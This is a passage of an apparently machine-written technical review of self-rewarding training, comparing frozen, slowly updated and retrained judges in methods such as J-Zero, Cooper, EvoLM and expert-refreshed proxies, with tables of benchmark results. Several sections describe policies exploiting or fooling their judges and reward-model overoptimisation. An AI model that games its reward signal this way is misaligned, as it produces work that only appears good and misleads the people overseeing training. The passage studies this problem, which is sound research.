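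The judge stays fixed in all of these runs, so they show that a frozen self-judge's score is useful but not that freezing the judge makes the score useful. The closest evidence comparing frozen and changing judges is still the SELF-JUDGE experiment, where the frozen copy did slightly better as judge than the current policy.

The distance penalty in this method is weak, with a $\beta$ of 0.01. In the ideal case of the DPO derivation, a reward difference of one vote in eight could change the odds between two answers by a factor of $e^{12.5}$, or about 270,000. The penalty can slow changes to the policy, but it hardly limits how far the policy eventually moves.

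Freezing the judge also does not correct mistakes it makes from the start. In one training problem, the corners of a quadrilateral lie on the sides of a 9-foot square and divide each side in the ratio 1 to 2, so the quadrilateral's area is 45 square feet. The model answered 36 both before and after training because it took the inner shape's sides to be 6 feet long. The researchers present this as a case where the policy's samples mostly agree on a wrong answer and the frozen judge also scores that answer fairly highly, so training reinforces it. The policy's answers also became less varied. The chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts fell from 0.57 to 0.54, compared with a fall to 0.48 with the hard vote.

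### Old answers on the losing side

*Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* anchors the training data instead of the judge. Its target is the shrinking difference between preferred and rejected answers. For one pair, the DPO gradient is

$$-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

where $m$ is the preference margin. At the start of a round $m$ is zero, so the first bracket is one half for every pair. The second bracket has to carry all the information, and its two terms nearly cancel when the answers are close paraphrases.

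The researchers prove that the second bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The constant depends on the pair, so the theorem explains why the gradient shrinks but doesn't predict how fast. They also ran a plain self-rewarding loop with Llama 3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the preferred and rejected answers. The gap between the scores fell to about a ninth of its initial size within four iterations.

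Their method restores the gap from both sides. In each iteration, the current model and the starting model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores all fourteen. The current model's best answer becomes the preferred one, and the lowest-scoring of the fourteen becomes the rejected one. If the current model's answers score between 3.5 and 4.5 and the starting model's between 2 and 4, the preferred answer scores 4.5 and the rejected one scores 2, instead of the 3.5 it would score if both came from the current model.

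DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers to each prompt. The current model scores them too, and the best one replaces the preferred answer if it scores higher. A second DPO run then starts from the current model and trains on the improved pairs to produce the model for the next iteration. Each iteration takes two DPO runs, so the researchers compared two iterations of their method with four of the plain loop. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with GPT-4o as the evaluator.

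| Method | DPO runs | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised starting model | 0 | 8.73 | 5.96 | 6.3 |
| Plain self-rewarding | 4 | 19.92 | 19.69 | 8.8 |
| Old rejected answers only | 4 | 25.73 | 29.06 | 13.4 |
| Old rejected answers and future model | 4 | 27.94 | 29.44 | 14.6 |

Most of the gain comes from the old rejected answers. The future model adds about 2 points on the corrected win rate and 1.2 on Arena-Hard, where scores have a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The benefit varies with the model. Compared with the plain loop, the corrected win rate rose from 21.53 to 34.01 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, from 35.57 to 38.70 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama, and only from 3.37 to 3.41 for a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

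This method still uses the current model as both the judge and the DPO reference, so nothing keeps the judge's standard fixed. The old answers could even speed up its drift. Suppose the policy picks up a habit, such as writing long introductions, and the judge starts to score it highly. The starting model's answers lack the habit, so they score badly, and the training pairs then contrast answers that have it with answers that don't. Roe and colleagues used almost this kind of pair in their DPO experiments, in which traits grew reliably.

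One habit visible in the published figures is writing longer answers. Answers on AlpacaEval 2 averaged 1,324 characters for the starting model, 1,882 after the plain loop and 2,063 after the anchored one. The win rate corrected for length also rose, so longer answers don't explain the whole gain.

The researchers also replaced the self-judge with Auto-J, a published judge model that stayed fixed. With its 13-billion-parameter version, Arena-Hard scores were 13.8 for the plain loop and 22.4 with the anchored data. The old answers therefore help under a frozen external judge as well, and on this benchmark a better judge helps with either kind of data. In the same run, however, the uncorrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose from 31.30 to 35.40 between the two iterations while the length-corrected rate fell from 26.61 to 19.87, which suggests that the answers had become much longer. Wider contrasts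 teach the policy the judge's preferences faster, whether those preferences are good or bad. The researchers also acknowledge that if self-rewarding brings no improvement, the past and future models have nothing to amplify.

### A toy world where true quality is known

A developer can let the judge learn during training and still control how quickly it changes. This is hard to study in real language models because nobody can measure the true quality of every possible answer. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) avoids the problem by using small recurrent networks as the policy and the judge, and by limiting answers to sequences of four tokens from a vocabulary of eight. The judge learns to agree partly with true quality before the loop starts, and can then change along with the policy. Because each of the 4,096 possible answers has a fixed true quality, the average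 quality of the policy's answers and the judge's rank correlation with true quality can be computed exactly at every stage.

| Judge | Final true quality | Final correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Co-evolving, updated after every policy update | 1.59 | 0.45 |
| Frozen | 1.61 | 0.72 |
| Periodically reset towards its starting state | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| Updated once per ten policy updates | 1.91 | 0.67 |
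| Updated once per ten, plus a few true labels | 1.98 | 0.72 |
| Corrected with true quality throughout | 2.21 | 0.99 |

With the co-evolving judge, quality rose in the first iteration and then almost stopped improving, while the judge's own estimate of quality kept rising. By the third iteration, the policy gave nearly the same answer every time. Freezing the judge prevented the drift, as the correlation shows, but hardly improved the answers. Updating the judge more slowly worked better, and Sarr suggests this is because the policy kept exploring for longer under a standard that was still mostly sound. With the slower judge, a 5% held-out set of answers with true labels gave a small further improvement.

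The policy trained with the slow judge wrote better answers than the one trained with the frozen judge, even though the slow judge ended with a lower correlation. So the correlation over all 4,096 answers doesn't predict well what a policy can learn. The judge's accuracy on the answers the policy writes and the variety the policy keeps probably matter more.

The gaps between the remedies are less certain than they look in the table. Each figure is an average over five runs, and one of the co-evolving runs got stuck at a much worse level than the others. When Sarr averaged several judges, the bad run disappeared, the other runs reached the same level as before, and the average across runs was 1.75. A typical co-evolving run may therefore have reached about 1.75 as well. If so, resetting the judge mostly avoided a bad run, and slow updates gained about 0.16 instead of 0.32. Sarr also reports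 only the best of several settings for each remedy, which favours the remedies over the two judges that had no settings to tune.

The larger limitation is that the experiment involves no language. It has no prompts, the judge cannot give reasons, and the policy has no style it could use to persuade the judge. With only 4,096 possible answers, the policy can also collapse within a few iterations, whereas a language model would take longer. The results are a reason to test slow judges in real training, but the figures won't apply there.

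### Slow judges in language models

Language models offer a smoother way to slow a judge down. Instead of updating the judge every tenth step, the developer keeps a running average of the policy's weights. With $\theta$ as the policy's weights and $\phi$ as the judge's, each step sets

$$\phi\leftarrow\tau\phi+(1-\tau)\theta$$

If the policy's weights move at a steady rate, the judge settles about $\tau/(1-\tau)$ steps behind them, or 999 steps when $\tau = 0.999$. After that, it moves as fast as the policy does. This kind of average delays the effect of the policy's mistakes on the judge, but unlike freezing or resetting the judge, it doesn't limit how far the judge can drift over a long run.

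Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025) use this setting in *RLP* to train a model to reason while it learns to predict ordinary text. The model writes a thought before the next word. Its reward is the log-probability it gives the real next word after the thought, minus the log-probability that a slowly updated copy gives that word without the thought. This is close to an intrinsic reward, although the real text supplies outside information about which prediction was right. They explain that the copy has to lag by a moderate amount because a frozen copy would end up too far from the evolving model to be an informative comparison, while a copy with no lag would push the log-ratio towards zero and invite "degenerate strategies".

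In *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a slowly updated copy of the policy supplies the labels for reinforcement learning. The copy answers each question several times, and the policy is rewarded for matching its most common answer. This is meant to avoid the self-confirmation of ordinary voting. The copy follows the policy quickly at first and more and more slowly later, so that its labels improve while the policy is improving fastest. It is also the reference model for GRPO's distance penalty. Because this reference moves, the penalty restrains the policy less than it would with a fixed reference.

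The evidence for using the slow copy's labels is mixed across benchmarks. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model trained on competition maths scored 92.4% on school maths problems with the slow copy's labels and 89.8% with ordinary voting. The scores were 53.5% and 49.1% on the AMC competition, and 14.5% and 15.8% on the harder AIME 2024. Training on the correct answers gave 87.3%, 54.2% and 17.2% on the same three tests. Zhang and colleagues mainly claim that a slow copy makes collapse less likely. These final scores can't test that claim, because ordinary voting didn't collapse in this run.

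### The cost of an old anchor

Comparing a policy with its own past also has practical drawbacks. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen team, describes models that predict what a computer environment will return after an agent's action, such as the text a terminal prints after a command. In one version of the training, a judge saw the real output and two predictions, one from the current policy and one from its starting checkpoint, and chose the prediction closer to the real output. The policy earned 1 if its prediction won and 0 if it lost.

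Training on this reward converged slowly, and the researchers attribute this to two problems. A reward of 0 or 1 carries little information, and the judge's choice was unstable when both predictions were plausible but worded differently, which added noise. They got better results by having the judge score each prediction from 1 to 5 on five criteria and combining those scores with automatic checks where the correct output was known.

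A fixed opponent probably also becomes less useful as training succeeds, because GRPO learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers. If the policy beats its starting checkpoint 95% of the time, all eight answers win in about two-thirds of groups ($0.95^8 \approx 0.66$), and the policy learns nothing from those groups. A reward for beating an old checkpoint therefore works best while the policy is still about as good as that checkpoint. Old rejected answers in DPO keep providing a training signal, because each round starts again from a margin of zero. They do become less relevant, since more of the training goes into steering the policy away from answers it has mostly stopped writing.

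An old judge loses value too, as a measurement in *When Models Judge Themselves* shows. On a sample of the geometry problems, the researchers compared the answer that the frozen judge rated highest with the one that got the most votes. Before training, the judge's choice was right 40.2% of the time and the vote's 36.3%. After training, the figures were 50.3% and 48.6%, and the two picked the same answer on 73.8% of questions, up from 41.2%. The researchers took the growing agreement as a sign that the two signals support each other. But the judge's advantage over the vote also fell from 3.9 points to 1.7, so the model had less to learn from it.

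Chu and colleagues retrain their judge to escape the judge ceiling, which also applies to a frozen copy of the policy. *When Models Judge Themselves* leaves this problem open and says that a judge should ideally raise its standards during training and decide when it needs an update. None of the methods here does that, so a developer has to choose the anchor's age in advance. The starting checkpoint is the most stable choice, but its verdicts become less reliable as the policy's answers move further each round from anything that checkpoint would have written. A more recent checkpoint is more familiar with those answers because it has already learned some of the policy's habits, including the bad ones.

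## Updating the judge with labels it did not produce

A developer can avoid choosing an anchor's age by retraining the judge every round on the policy's newest answers, with labels the judge did not produce. The judge then co-evolves with the policy.

The case for this design assumes that a frozen judge eventually reaches its judge ceiling and that a judge trained on its own verdicts, as in Meta-Rewarding, tends towards self-confirmation. It also assumes that labels from some other source can show which of the policy's current answers is better.

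It is safer to say that a frozen judge eventually stops helping than that improvement always ends at the judge's ceiling. Kenton and colleagues' policy exploited its judge while the judge could still tell good solutions from bad. Retraining the judge could help whether or not the policy has reached the ceiling, since it can teach the judge to reject the answers that fool it.

The most important assumption is that another source can correct the judge, and a source can be independent without meeting it. Suppose a judge ranks 70% of the policy's current pairs correctly and an outside source ranks 66% correctly, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 pairs, the source would correct 198 of the judge's 300 mistakes but overturn 238 of its 700 correct verdicts, so a judge that adopted every label would get worse. A less accurate source can still help if its errors are random, because training averages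 them out, while a judge's own errors tend to be systematic. So the source should either be more accurate than the judge on the answers the policy writes now, or make errors that don't all favor the same kind of answer.

### Labels from how an answer was made

J-Zero, by Chu and colleagues, trains three models in a loop. A task writer invents tasks, a solver answers them, and a judge scores the answers. The task writer and solver start as copies of one base model, a Qwen3 with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model already published by other researchers. In each round, the task writer gets 5 updates, the solver 15 and the judge 8.

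The task writer's reward is 1 minus the judge's average score for the solver's answers, less a penalty for tasks that nearly duplicate others in the batch, so it learns to write tasks that the solver handles badly. J-Zero then draws a larger pool of tasks and keeps those where the judge's scores for the solver's answers vary most. This selection should also postpone the judge ceiling, although the variation can come from noise in the judge. The solver trains on the selected tasks with GRPO.

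The judge trains on two kinds of answer pairs from held-out tasks. In a *role pair*, the solver's answer ranks above the task writer's answer to the same task, because only the solver has trained to answer well. In a *decomposition pair*, the task writer splits the task into three to five subtasks, the solver answers each, and the task writer combines the results into one answer. This combined answer ranks above the solver's one-shot attempt. Decomposition pairs are meant to show the judge better answers than the solver can yet write in one attempt.

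With $J(x,y)$ as the judge's score, $y^+$ as the answer ranked higher and $y^-$ as the other, the judge minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(J(x,y^+)-J(x,y^-)\big)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, and as in DPO, it gives the most weight to pairs on which the model disagrees with the label. That is desirable when the label is right, but it makes a wrong label more harmful when the judge's own verdict was correct.

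The judge still influences the answers in these pairs, because the solver trains on the judge's scores. If the solver finds a trick that fools the judge, the answer with the trick is the preferred one in role pairs, and the update reinforces the judge's error. Decomposition pairs may reduce the error, because the one-shot answer with the trick is the rejected one, but not if the solver's answers to the subtasks also contain the trick.

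### Retraining the judge or keeping it frozen

The table gives J-Zero's results with a 4-billion-parameter policy. "Checkable tasks" averages scores on benchmarks of maths, general reasoning and instruction following, and "open-ended tasks" averages scores on three benchmarks graded by larger Qwen and Gemma models.

| Judge | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before training) | 44.91 | 9.58 |
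| 8B, frozen | 52.72 | 16.37 |
| 8B, retrained on role pairs only | 53.20 | 18.71 |
| 8B, retrained on decomposition pairs only | 53.68 | 19.55 |
| 8B, retrained on both | 54.38 | 20.81 |
| 3B, frozen | 52.06 | 19.58 |
| 3B, retrained on both | 52.62 | 22.33 |

The frozen 8B judge produced most of the improvement, 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 on open-ended ones. The frozen and retrained runs stayed close together for three rounds, then the frozen run levelled off while the retrained one kept improving through round ten.

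Chu and colleagues conclude from the shape of the curve that the solver had reached the frozen judge's ceiling, but they don't measure how well the judge ranked the solver's later answers. Three rounds amount to only 45 solver updates, which is early for a 4-billion-parameter base model to outgrow a reward model twice its size that ranks about 93% of benchmark pairs correctly. The curve would also flatten if the solver were exploiting the judge.

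On open-ended tasks, the frozen 3B judge beat the frozen 8B judge by 3.2 points, which is most of the 4.4 points that retraining added to the 8B judge. Either the smaller judge had a higher ceiling, or scores vary by several points for reasons unrelated to the ceiling. The paper gives only one score per configuration, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Still, retraining helped in all four comparisons (both judge sizes on both kinds of task), and this consistency is better evidence that retraining helps than the size of any single gap.

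The comparison between frozen and retrained judges comes from one system and one 4-billion-parameter policy, and no policy in the paper exceeded 8 billion parameters. The full method improved a 3-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Llama policy by 1.9 points on checkable tasks and 0.35 on open-ended ones, but that experiment had no frozen-judge control. Despite the "zero data" in the paper's title, the judge is a separate reward model that had learned people's preferences before the loop began. The ablation therefore shows that such a model can usefully keep learning, but not that a loop can build a judge from its own output.

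### How often J-Zero's labels were right

Chu and colleagues checked their labels by asking Claude Opus 4.8 to pick the better answer in every training pair, showing each pair in both orders and dropping ties. In role pairs, the solver's answer won 87.9% of comparisons in the first round. That share later fell to about 66%, which they attribute to harder tasks that neither model answers well.

Decomposed answers won 21.1% of comparisons in the first round and fewer than half in each of the first three, because splitting a task helps only once the solver can handle the parts. They won the majority from round four onwards, and eventually 70% to 80%.

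The judge trained on equal numbers of both kinds, so about 54% of its training labels were right in the first round, barely better than chance. The errors were also systematic, because the label in a decomposition pair always favours the decomposed answer. The judge therefore learns to reward whatever distinguishes decomposed answers, which were usually the worse ones in round one.

Another possible reason the two curves diverge after round three is that the labels in decomposition pairs became mostly correct in round four. Before then, the retrained judge had little chance to improve on the frozen one. This could be true even if the frozen judge had also stopped helping the model improve.

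The judge trained only on decomposition pairs also beat the frozen judge, by 1.0 and 3.2 points, which is harder to explain because its early labels were probably mostly wrong. Its updates were few and small, so the early mistakes may have had little effect before later labels corrected them. Alternatively, a judge whose weights keep changing may be harder to exploit, whatever it learns. A control run that retrained the judge on randomly chosen winners would distinguish between these explanations.

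The gain in the judge's RM-Bench score gives some reassurance that it did not learn to prefer polish, at least on other models' answers. Over the run, its accuracy rose from 85.08% to 89.85% on the hard pairs, where the better answer is the plainer one, and fell by 0.74 points on the easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one. It remains unknown whether the labels were more accurate than the judge on the solver's answers. The same audit could have tested this if it had also covered the judge's verdicts.

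### Correct answers from a rule, wrong ones to order

Where a reference answer exists, a developer can get better labels. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model alongside a policy on maths problems, and a rule-based checker picks the examples by extracting each solution's final answer and comparing it with the reference. In the paper's test, 345 of the 360 solutions the checker accepted were correct (96%), but it accepted only 63% of the 549 correct solutions, because many had their answers in an unexpected format.

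Such a rule would penalize more than a third of correct solutions if it were used as the reward, but to supply labels for a judge it only has to be right about the solutions it accepts. At every training step, Hong and colleagues take an accepted solution from the policy's new samples and have another language model rewrite it to end in a wrong answer. They train the reward model, which is also given the reference answer, to score the original above the rewritten version, using the same loss as J-Zero's judge. They train the policy on the reward model's scores, so a correct solution in an unusual format can still earn a reward.

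These labels come closer to meeting the condition than J-Zero's, because the rule is independent of the reward model and rarely accepts a wrong solution. The wrong examples are less reliable. The rule also checks that each rewritten solution is wrong, but it misses 37% of correct solutions, so it would label some correct rewrites as wrong. A different model also writes the wrong examples, so the reward model could learn to recognise that model's style. It would then raise its scores for all of the policy's solutions. GRPO would cancel out this increase when it subtracts the group's average, so the update would have taught nothing about correctness.

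Hong and colleagues report a gain of 0.54% in average accuracy for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy, and less exploitation than with a fixed reward model. Because the accuracy gain is small, the method is more interesting as protection against exploitation. Its use is limited because it needs reference answers, and judges are most needed for tasks that lack them.

### Refreshing a cheap judge from an expert

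For open-ended tasks, independent labels can come from an expert who grades a small share of the answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tests this with a stronger model in place of the human expert. It covers experiment plans by Claude Haiku 4.5 and short stories by Qwen3-8B. Claude Opus 4.1 grades the stories.

The expert first grades each answer in a batch from the starting policy with a detailed critique and a score from 0 to 100. A *proxy*, which begins as a copy of the same starting model, then trains to reproduce the expert's whole written assessment. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for a few hundred steps. The expert then grades a new batch from the changed policy, the proxy trains on those assessments, and the policy continues training on the updated proxy's scores.

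The paper measures success against a policy trained directly on the expert's scores. That policy needed on the order of 100,000 expert gradings, and its expert score rose by 39 points on stories and 18 on experiment plans. The table shows how much of that rise each refresh schedule recovered.

| Policy and task | Gradings before training | Steps between refreshes | Gradings per refresh | Share of the rise recovered |
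|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, stories | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Haiku 4.5, experiment plans | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Haiku 4.5, experiment plans | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

On stories, the full rise took a third of the expert gradings that direct training used, and 80% of the rise took as little as a twentieth. On experiment plans, a tenth was enough for the full rise. A proxy that used the expert's grading prompt and was never refreshed recovered 8% of the rise on stories and 39% on experiment plans before the policy began to exploit it.

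The written critiques mattered more than the scores. When a proxy was trained only to predict the expert's scores, on as many gradings as the largest story run used, the policy exploited it less than 200 steps after each refresh. Proxies trained on the critiques alone did as well as those trained on both. Unlike a score, a critique explains why a story is weak, so the proxy can apply the reason to new stories.

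Changing the proxy's instructions instead of its weights worked poorly. When the expert's grades were turned into written criteria for the proxy, the policy recovered at most about 35% on either task, and later rewrites of the criteria added little. For Haiku, this was no better than the 39% recovered with the unrefreshed proxy.

A refresh seems to help by showing the proxy new kinds of answer. In the story experiments, the researchers trained new policies from scratch on the proxy from each round. Policies trained on the first-round proxy, which had seen only the starting policy's stories, didn't recover the whole rise, but those trained on the second- and third-round proxies did. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) is consistent with this. It simulates the loop, using a "gold-standard" reward model to stand in for true quality. Retraining the judge each round reduced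 exploitation, but the benefit began to level off after three rounds and exploitation never disappeared. Restarting from the base policy each round was the most robust choice, though it left less room for optimisation.

### What refreshing leaves unsolved

Between refreshes, the proxy is a frozen judge, with the usual risks over a shorter period. The policy can exploit it, and the researchers found the damage hard to undo. Two of the story schedules recovered only 80%, mainly because training became unstable in later rounds.

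Choosing the interval in advance is also difficult. The paper estimates how much one training step will raise the expert's score from how well the proxy's scores track the expert's within each group of answers, which is essentially the covariance between score and quality that governs a fixed judge. The estimate was too optimistic and usually predicted a rise even while the expert's score was falling. This is probably in part because policies sometimes suddenly began producing incoherent or very long answers, which a formula for small steps doesn't capture. Measuring the proxy's agreement reliably also takes about 1,000 expert gradings, which offsets some of the gradings saved.

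The expert never changes, so its limits and errors pass to the proxy. The experiments can't detect those errors because they measure success by the expert's score. Even direct training on the expert's scores eventually made the policy's answers nearly identical, and the researchers stopped those runs by hand. The experiments also covered only two tasks, with one or two seeds per method. A human expert would be slower and less consistent than the model used as the expert.

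### Training the criteria instead of the judge

EvoLM, from Li and colleagues, tests the ceiling premise in the opposite way, by keeping its 1.7-billion-parameter judge frozen while the policy, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, learns to write the judge's criteria.

The criteria writer trains on pairs of answers with a known order. Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the judge's scores, between 0 and 1, for the better and worse answer under a given set of criteria. The writer's reward is

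$$0.7\,(s^+-s^-)+0.3\,f$$

where $f$ is 1 if the criteria follow the required format and 0 otherwise. If the judge scores the two answers 0.8 and 0.5, well-formed criteria earn 0.51. Criteria that leave the scores equal earn only the 0.30 for format. Useful criteria are therefore those with which this particular small judge can separate good answers from bad.

The order within a pair mostly comes from time. The better answer comes from the current policy and the worse one from 20 to 100 steps earlier. Li and colleagues also tried two other constructions. In one, the policy reads its answer, guesses what the question was and answers that guess, and the answer to the guessed question ranks lower. In the other, an answer written with the criteria in view ranks above one written without them. (The paper's description of the method has all three active by default, but its ablation tables list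 the time-based pairs alone as the main configuration.)

None of these labels uses the judge's verdict, but the time-based ones can still be wrong if the policy has started to exploit the judge. The criteria writer is then rewarded for criteria that lead the judge to score the exploit even higher. Unlike Chu and colleagues, Li and colleagues don't audit their labels. The guessed-question pairs avoid the problem because neither answer has to come from a later stage of training. Policies trained with them averaged 68.6 on twelve benchmarks, against 69.3 for the time-based pairs, so the benchmarks give no sign that the time-based labels were wrong.

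### Does the size of a frozen judge limit the policy?

Li and colleagues trained the same policy with frozen judges of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The table also shows how often each judge picked the best answer on RewardBench 2 when using the trained criteria.

| Frozen judge | RewardBench 2 | Policy, average of twelve benchmarks | Policy, HumanEval+ (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.1 | 67.9 | 78.8 |
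| 1.7B | 46.0 | 69.3 | 86.2 |
| 4B | 61.6 | 66.5 | 72.3 |
| 8B | 59.5 | 67.1 | 72.9 |
| 14B | 67.6 | 69.0 | 85.1 |
| 32B | 66.5 | 67.7 | 76.6 |

Larger judges were much more accurate, but they didn't produce better policies. The policy trained with the 0.6B judge beat those trained with the 4B, 8B and 32B judges, which would be surprising if a judge's ability capped the policy. Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the criteria matters more than the judge's ability. They suggest that a larger judge can work with vague criteria, which puts less pressure on the writer to make them precise.

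The benchmarks may also be too insensitive to judge quality to show a ceiling. The 0.6B judge is about as accurate as guessing among four answers, so good verdicts on answers like those in RewardBench 2 can't explain much of its policy's score. The six judges fall in the same order on HumanEval+ alone as on the twelve-benchmark average, and removing that benchmark shrinks the spread between policies from 2.8 points to about 1.8. A run without the format reward ended with only 23% of its criteria in a valid format, yet its policy averaged 69.5, slightly above the main result. The main comparison doesn't include the untrained policy, so it is unclear how much any of these judges improved it. *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, another version of the EvoLM paper, reports 70.0 with a 0.6B judge after replacing the score margin with a reward of 1 or 0. That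 is 2.1 points above the figure in the table, a gap about as large as most of the differences between judges.

The same benchmarks can reveal a harmful reward. A policy trained on an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model, which scores answers without criteria, averaged only 59.7, even though that reward model scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2. J-Zero's frozen 8B judge comes from the same line of models, but it raised a base model's score by several points. The two experiments used different starting policies and benchmarks, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a judge can help a weak policy and be exploited by a stronger one.

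Most of EvoLM's 9.6-point lead over the reward model came from using explicit criteria rather than from updating the criteria writer. With the same frozen 1.7B judge, the policy averaged 67.5 when the criteria came from an untrained Qwen3-8B that was never updated, 68.0 to 68.3 when the writer was trained first and then frozen, and 69.3 when the writer was updated throughout. A 7-billion-parameter OLMo policy scored 64.0 with an updated writer and 63.9 with fixed criteria.

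EvoLM also partly moves the ceiling from the judge to the model that writes its criteria. For a question about the largest rectangle with a perimeter of 48, the untrained writer's criteria called for a correct method. The trained writer put 80% of the weight on whether the answer was 144. A 1.7B judge can apply that reliably, but only because the writer has already solved the problem. If the writer gets a problem wrong, its criterion contains the wrong answer and the judge rewards that answer, much as a majority vote rewards a shared mistake. Li and colleagues also tried a separate model as the criteria writer, and the policy's average was again 69.3, but that model was another copy of Qwen3-8B, so it began with the same gaps in its knowledge.
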